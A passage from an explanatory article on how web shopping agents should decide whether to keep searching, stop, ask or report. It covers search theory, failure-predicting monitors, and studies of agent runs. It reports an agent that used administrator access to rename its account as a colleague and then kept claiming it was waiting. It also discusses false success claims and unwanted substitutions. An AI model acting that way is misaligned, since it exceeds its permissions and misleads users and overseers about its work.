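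If finding the button is worth $1 to the shopper and each look costs 3 cents, another look is worthwhile when it has more than a 3% chance of success. In the earlier calculation, an agent that was 95% sure a page had a button, and didn't see it on the first screen, still had a 79% chance of finding it further down. If half of the buttons missing from the first screen are on the next one, a single scroll has about a 40% chance of finding the button, so the agent would spend 3 cents to gain about 40 cents on average.

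Each look that finds nothing lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. The table continues the button example, assuming that each new screen contains half of the remaining buttons. It also covers a search for a product that the shop has a 60% chance of stocking, assuming that each new query or category finds a stocked product half the time. All of these figures are illustrative except the 80% of targets on the first screen.

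| Empty looks so far | Chance that the next screen shows the button | Chance that the next search finds the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 21% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 24% | 8% |
| 4 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 6 | 5% | 1% |
| 7 | 3% | 1% |

At 3 cents per screen or search, the agent should read up to seven screens for the button, or until the page ends, and try up to five searches for the product. If each screen or search cost 10 cents, it should stop after five screens for the button or three searches for the product.

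These numbers apply only if each look is new. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) describes the standard model, in which every search of a box has the same independent chance of finding an object hidden there. That assumption doesn't suit web agents well, because an agent that overlooks a button in a screenshot will probably overlook it again in the same screenshot, and a repeated query normally returns the same list. The chance of success for a repeated look is close to zero, so an agent following the rule would stop scrolling back and forth almost immediately.

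The rule can't help an agent that treats the first screen as the whole page, because that agent will set p near zero.

### Why a one-step rule can stop too soon

In the standard search problem, which mathematicians have studied since the mid-twentieth century, an object is hidden in one of several boxes. Each box has a probability p of containing the object, a chance q that a search will find it if it is there, and an effort c that each search takes. David Blackwell showed that the searcher uses the least effort on average by always searching the box with the highest p × q ÷ c and updating the probabilities after each miss. An agent should therefore try a search query with a 20% chance of success that takes one action before a category with a 50% chance that takes four.

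In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross added a reward for finding the object and the option of stopping. If the reward is the same in every box, the best strategy at each point is either to search a box with the highest ratio or to stop, but this result doesn't determine when to stop.

The one-step rule can get that second decision wrong, because finding one box empty makes the others more likely to hold the product. Suppose a product worth $1 to the shopper has a 45% chance of being in one long category, a 45% chance of being in another, and a 10% chance of not being in the shop. Searching either category costs 50 cents. The first search has an expected value of 45 cents, less than its cost, so an agent following the one-step rule stops. But if the first category is empty, the chance that the product is in the second rises to 82% (0.45 ÷ 0.55), and searching there is worth about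 82 cents. An agent that searches the first category, and then the second if the first is empty, has a 90% chance of success at an average cost of 77.5 cents, for an expected gain of 12.5 cents.

*Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* covers a search much like a web agent's, in which the object may be somewhere that can't be searched and the searcher incurs a penalty for stopping without it. If there are m places to search and the size of the penalty meets a certain condition, the searcher can find the best stopping rule by planning m looks ahead. An agent with three places left should therefore consider plans of up to three looks before it quits.

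Looking one step ahead is enough when the places to search are independent. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) summarises a 1979 result by the economist Martin Weitzman about a searcher choosing which boxes to open. Each box has a "reservation value", the minimum value that justifies opening it. The searcher opens boxes from the highest reservation value down, and stops when the best reward found exceeds the reservation values of all the unopened boxes. If each box either has the product or doesn't, and the searcher has found nothing yet, this amounts to the one-step rule. It would suit an agent checking ten unrelated shops, where failing to find the product in one doesn't change the chance of finding it in the next. A search within one shop usually can't be treated this way, because the places to look aren't independent.

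A one-step rule also undervalues actions that only open the way to other places. Clicking a menu has almost no chance of revealing the product itself, so the rule would never choose it. The full calculation counts what the agent can do afterwards:

value of continuing = −c + expected value of the best choice after the look

*Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) uses this form, in which the searcher pays for a look, observes the result, updates its beliefs and then decides again. Solving this exactly for a shop would be impractical, but an agent can get most of the benefit by valuing short plans instead of single clicks. For example, "open the menu, choose Grinders and read the list" might cost 9 cents and have a 30% chance of success, which makes the plan as a whole worth trying.

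### Ending runs that are likely to fail

A run can also be hopeless because of the agent, even when the shop has the product. Models are slow to detect this. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on a box-pushing puzzle, question answering, coding and warehouse planning. They then replayed each run and, at every step, asked the same model how much more it would need to spend or whether finishing had become impossible. In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

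Stopping a run at the first "impossible" warning would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It would have saved almost no tokens on question answering, because those runs were too short for the warning to come in time.

Other researchers have tried to detect failure sooner, using different signals:

- Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models on finished coding runs. At steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, the models read the last three actions and their results and estimate the chance that the run will fail.
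- Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, read the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it writes. A simple statistical classifier checks them in each of the first six rounds.
- Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a coding task and the agent's last eight steps.
- Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, asked the agent's own model after every step whether the agent should exit, or added an exit instruction to its prompt. They used older open models in text games and simulated homes.

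| Method | Tasks and agent | Computation saved | Successful runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, StopLoss | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% lower cost per success | 1.0% |
| The same | SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.2% lower cost per success | 27.8% |
| The same | SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% lower cost per success | 8.4% |
| Ruan and colleagues | WebShop, three small models | 25–55% of tokens | About 10% |
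| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, four models | 14.6–20.4% of tokens | About 5% |
| Lu and colleagues, exit question | Simulated homes, Llama 3.1 70B | 29% of steps | Success rate fell from 76.1% to 70.2% |

The WebShop result is the most relevant to a missing product. When the target was stricter, with only 5% of successful runs lost, the token savings fell to 14–42%. The method needs access to the model's internal activations, which companies don't usually provide for their commercial models. A version that used only the agent's visible behaviour did much worse. At the stricter target, it saved 9.9% of tokens for the model with the largest savings, compared with 41.6% when using activations.

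Lu and colleagues' results also show that permission to quit can lower a model's success rate. In the simulated homes, adding an exit instruction to the prompt cut a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's rate from 58.2% to 31.3%. With the separate exit question, the rate was 57.5%. The instruction allowed the agent to exit when "no further progress is likely", a criterion as loose as the one in WebArena's "N/A" sentence.

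### When early stopping pays

A monitor costs money too, and every successful run it ends has to be counted against the savings. Let g be the share of the running cost that the monitor avoids, m its own cost as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful runs it ends by mistake. StopLoss compares the cost of each success with and without monitoring:

cost per success with monitoring ÷ cost without = (1 − g + m) ÷ (1 − r)

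Monitoring lowers the cost per success only if g is greater than m + r. When Claude Opus 5 judged the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it avoided 16.0% of the running cost, but its own calls added 44.9%. The cost per success rose by 34.7%, although Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure in the study. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20 to judge 425 runs that had cost $28.44 to complete, while the small StopLoss models checked the same runs for $0.44.

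Stopping runs early can keep the cost per success low but leave users with fewer finished tasks. On SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the StopLoss monitor stopped about 30 of the 69 runs that would have failed and about 40 of the 144 that would have succeeded, even though its threshold had been set on other tasks to lose no more than 5% of successes. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

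The measure counts every success equally, whichever task it comes from. That may suit a company processing thousands of interchangeable tasks, but a shopper whose order the monitor stopped gains nothing when someone else's order takes fewer steps. In a grid-world game, Lu and colleagues' exit question cut a small Llama model's average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6 and its success rate from 41.1% to 16.1%. By the formula above, not counting the question itself, each success took 38% fewer steps, but most people would still prefer the agent without the question, which succeeded more than twice as often.

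Using these monitors to decide that a product is missing has another problem. They learn to predict whether this agent will fail, and an agent that habitually gives up on the first screen is very likely to fail. A monitor can therefore correctly predict failure even when the button is one scroll away. After a warning, the agent should try a different approach before reporting that the task is impossible.

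Two of the studies tested that kind of response. In one, Wang and colleagues restarted coding runs that had been stopped and let the new run inspect, use or ignore the first run's code changes. With a monitor that was allowed to stop 25% of successful runs, the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, and token use rose by 43.8%. When the new run kept nothing from the first, the success rate was only 66.8%. For a shopping agent, the equivalent of those code changes would be the kind of search record described earlier.

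Lu and colleagues instead handed the remaining steps to a stronger model when the first agent exited early. The success rate in the simulated homes rose by more than ten percentage points within the same 40-step limit. The stronger model completed seven tasks that the first agent would have failed even with all 40 steps, but the early exit lost two tasks that the first agent would have completed.

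### Why halfway is a poor time to judge

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's uncertainty gives a useful early warning on long research tasks. Five open models searched the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also calculated uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to their own words.

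Each signal's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Halfway through a run, no signal averaged above 0.60, and at 90% none reached 0.70. At the final step, the models' stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85.

The main reason seems to be that agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents clearly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs and averaged 8.5 changes per run. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The fourth search led to the right person, and by the seventh step the agent's confidence was 95%. A monitor that stopped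 the agent when its confidence was lowest would have ended the run just before it succeeded.

Suppose a program stopped every run in which confidence was below 80% at the halfway point. About 68% of the stopped runs would have failed, only slightly more than the 62% of all runs that failed, so the signal adds little. The rule would also stop nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded, based on the averages Li and colleagues report.

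Halfway confidence was more useful in coding tasks, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 across three models. Li and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's early actions change files and limit what it can do later, while a research agent can drop a search and try another without lasting effects. They didn't test shopping, but looking for a product is closer to research in this respect, at least until the agent changes the cart.

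This conflicts less with the early-stopping results than it first appears to. StopLoss's main monitor was also weak at ranking runs, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 when it compared them at points where they had cost similar amounts. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped few runs that would have succeeded because it acted only on extreme scores, and it caught just 5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures. Ruan and colleagues got much better predictions in WebShop, scoring about 0.90 by the third round for one model. But they trained their classifier on internal activations, which Li and colleagues didn't test, and their shopping runs lasted at most ten rounds.

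For long searches, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and then checking its confidence. They compared two existing methods: one made the agent pause and reflect whenever its confidence dropped during a run, and the other restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90%, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three sets of questions. This supports the earlier suggestion to check a claim such as "this shop doesn't sell it" when the agent tries to stop.

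### What too much persistence costs

When an agent keeps looking for too long, the most common result is wasted work. In Lu and colleagues' simulated homes, a small Llama model took an average of 33.4 steps per run, 13.8 of them after its last progress in a run that failed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a related fault, "termination miss", in which an agent keeps reasoning or using tools after giving its final answer. Gan and colleagues found hardly any such failures on WebArena-Lite, so termination miss may matter less than looping for web agents.

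An unwanted purchase can cost far more than the tokens an agent uses. An agent that isn't allowed to stop until it buys something has a reason to accept a near match, such as brown chocolate bars instead of green ones. The agent in Shen and colleagues' tests made the same kind of substitution when it submitted a project from the wrong year after noting that the project didn't qualify, although no money was spent in that case.

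Retries can also repeat a purchase. Ordinary software can guard against this by attaching an identifier to each request so that the receiving system recognises a duplicate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this safeguard may fail with an agent, because the agent rewrites its request on each retry and the second one may look like a new order.

The same paper describes an agent that went beyond its task when it couldn't find something. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Turner, then sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. By the end, it had not copied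 any code or restored the account's name.

That agent was persistent by any simple measure. Telling it to keep going would have made the run longer and might have led it to make more changes to other people's accounts. OpenAI's 2026 guidance for GPT-6.2 guards against this by limiting persistence to authorised steps.

When an agent decides whether to keep looking, it should compare only the places it is allowed to look. It shouldn't open an administrator page that the user never mentioned, even if that is the only route likely to succeed. Wang, Wen and colleagues define a task by its goal, the conditions that must stay true, the actions the agent is allowed to take, and its budget. Under this definition, reaching the goal through a forbidden action doesn't count as proper completion, while a permitted refusal or request for help counts as a safe ending.

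### Report, ask or claim success

An agent that stops without finding the product can report what it tried, ask the user what to do, or falsely claim success. Asking is better than reporting if the user's answer could change what happens next. Otherwise, the agent should report what it tried.

Suppose the user asks for a green kettle and the shop has it only in red. An acceptable substitute is worth $2 to the user, an unwanted one costs $5 in money and trouble, and answering a question takes 25 cents' worth of the user's time. If the agent asks and the user declines the red kettle, the agent stops and reports that it didn't find a green one. The table shows the average value of each choice, where reporting immediately counts as zero.

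| Chance that the user would accept red | Buy it without asking | Ask first | Report and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$4.30 | −$0.05 | $0 |
| 30% | −$2.90 | $0.35 | $0 |
| 60% | −$0.80 | $0.95 | $0 |
| 97% | $1.79 | $1.69 | $0 |

Asking the user is best when the chance that they would accept a substitute is between about 13% and 95%. Above that range, buying without asking is slightly better, but the agent should do it only if the user has allowed substitutes. When there is no near match and nothing for the user to decide, a report is better than a question, which would only pass the search back to the user.

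An agent that asks a question has to reach the right person and stop acting while it waits. The agent in the software company did neither. Its program could have ended the turn after one message and resumed when a reply arrived, which would have avoided most of the 81 turns.

Besides listing what the agent searched, a report should mention anything it changed, such as an item left in the cart. For example, the agent could write, "I searched for 'green kettle' and checked all 14 kettles in the Kitchen category. The closest was red. I haven't bought anything." This is short, and the user can act on it. Requiring such evidence seems to add little work or expense. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) found that a requirement like this reduced unsupported early endings in simulated tool-use tasks, while adding an average of 0.9 turns and about a quarter of a cent per run.

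A confidence figure is less helpful to a shopper than to a program. In Li and colleagues' research runs, the models were 77% confident on average at the halfway point and 65% confident at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. A program can use the final figure to decide which runs to retry, but a shopper who takes "65% sure" literally will trust the agent too much.

False completion, where the agent reports success on a task it hasn't completed, is the worst ending, partly because it wastes the user's time. Someone who needs a kettle by Friday may discover the problem only when the wrong one arrives or none does. If the agent had reported the failure on Monday, they would have had time to try another shop.

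A false ending sometimes comes from the program that runs the agents rather than from the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share a task. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Training a model to admit failure wouldn't fix this, so the program has to report that the run crashed.
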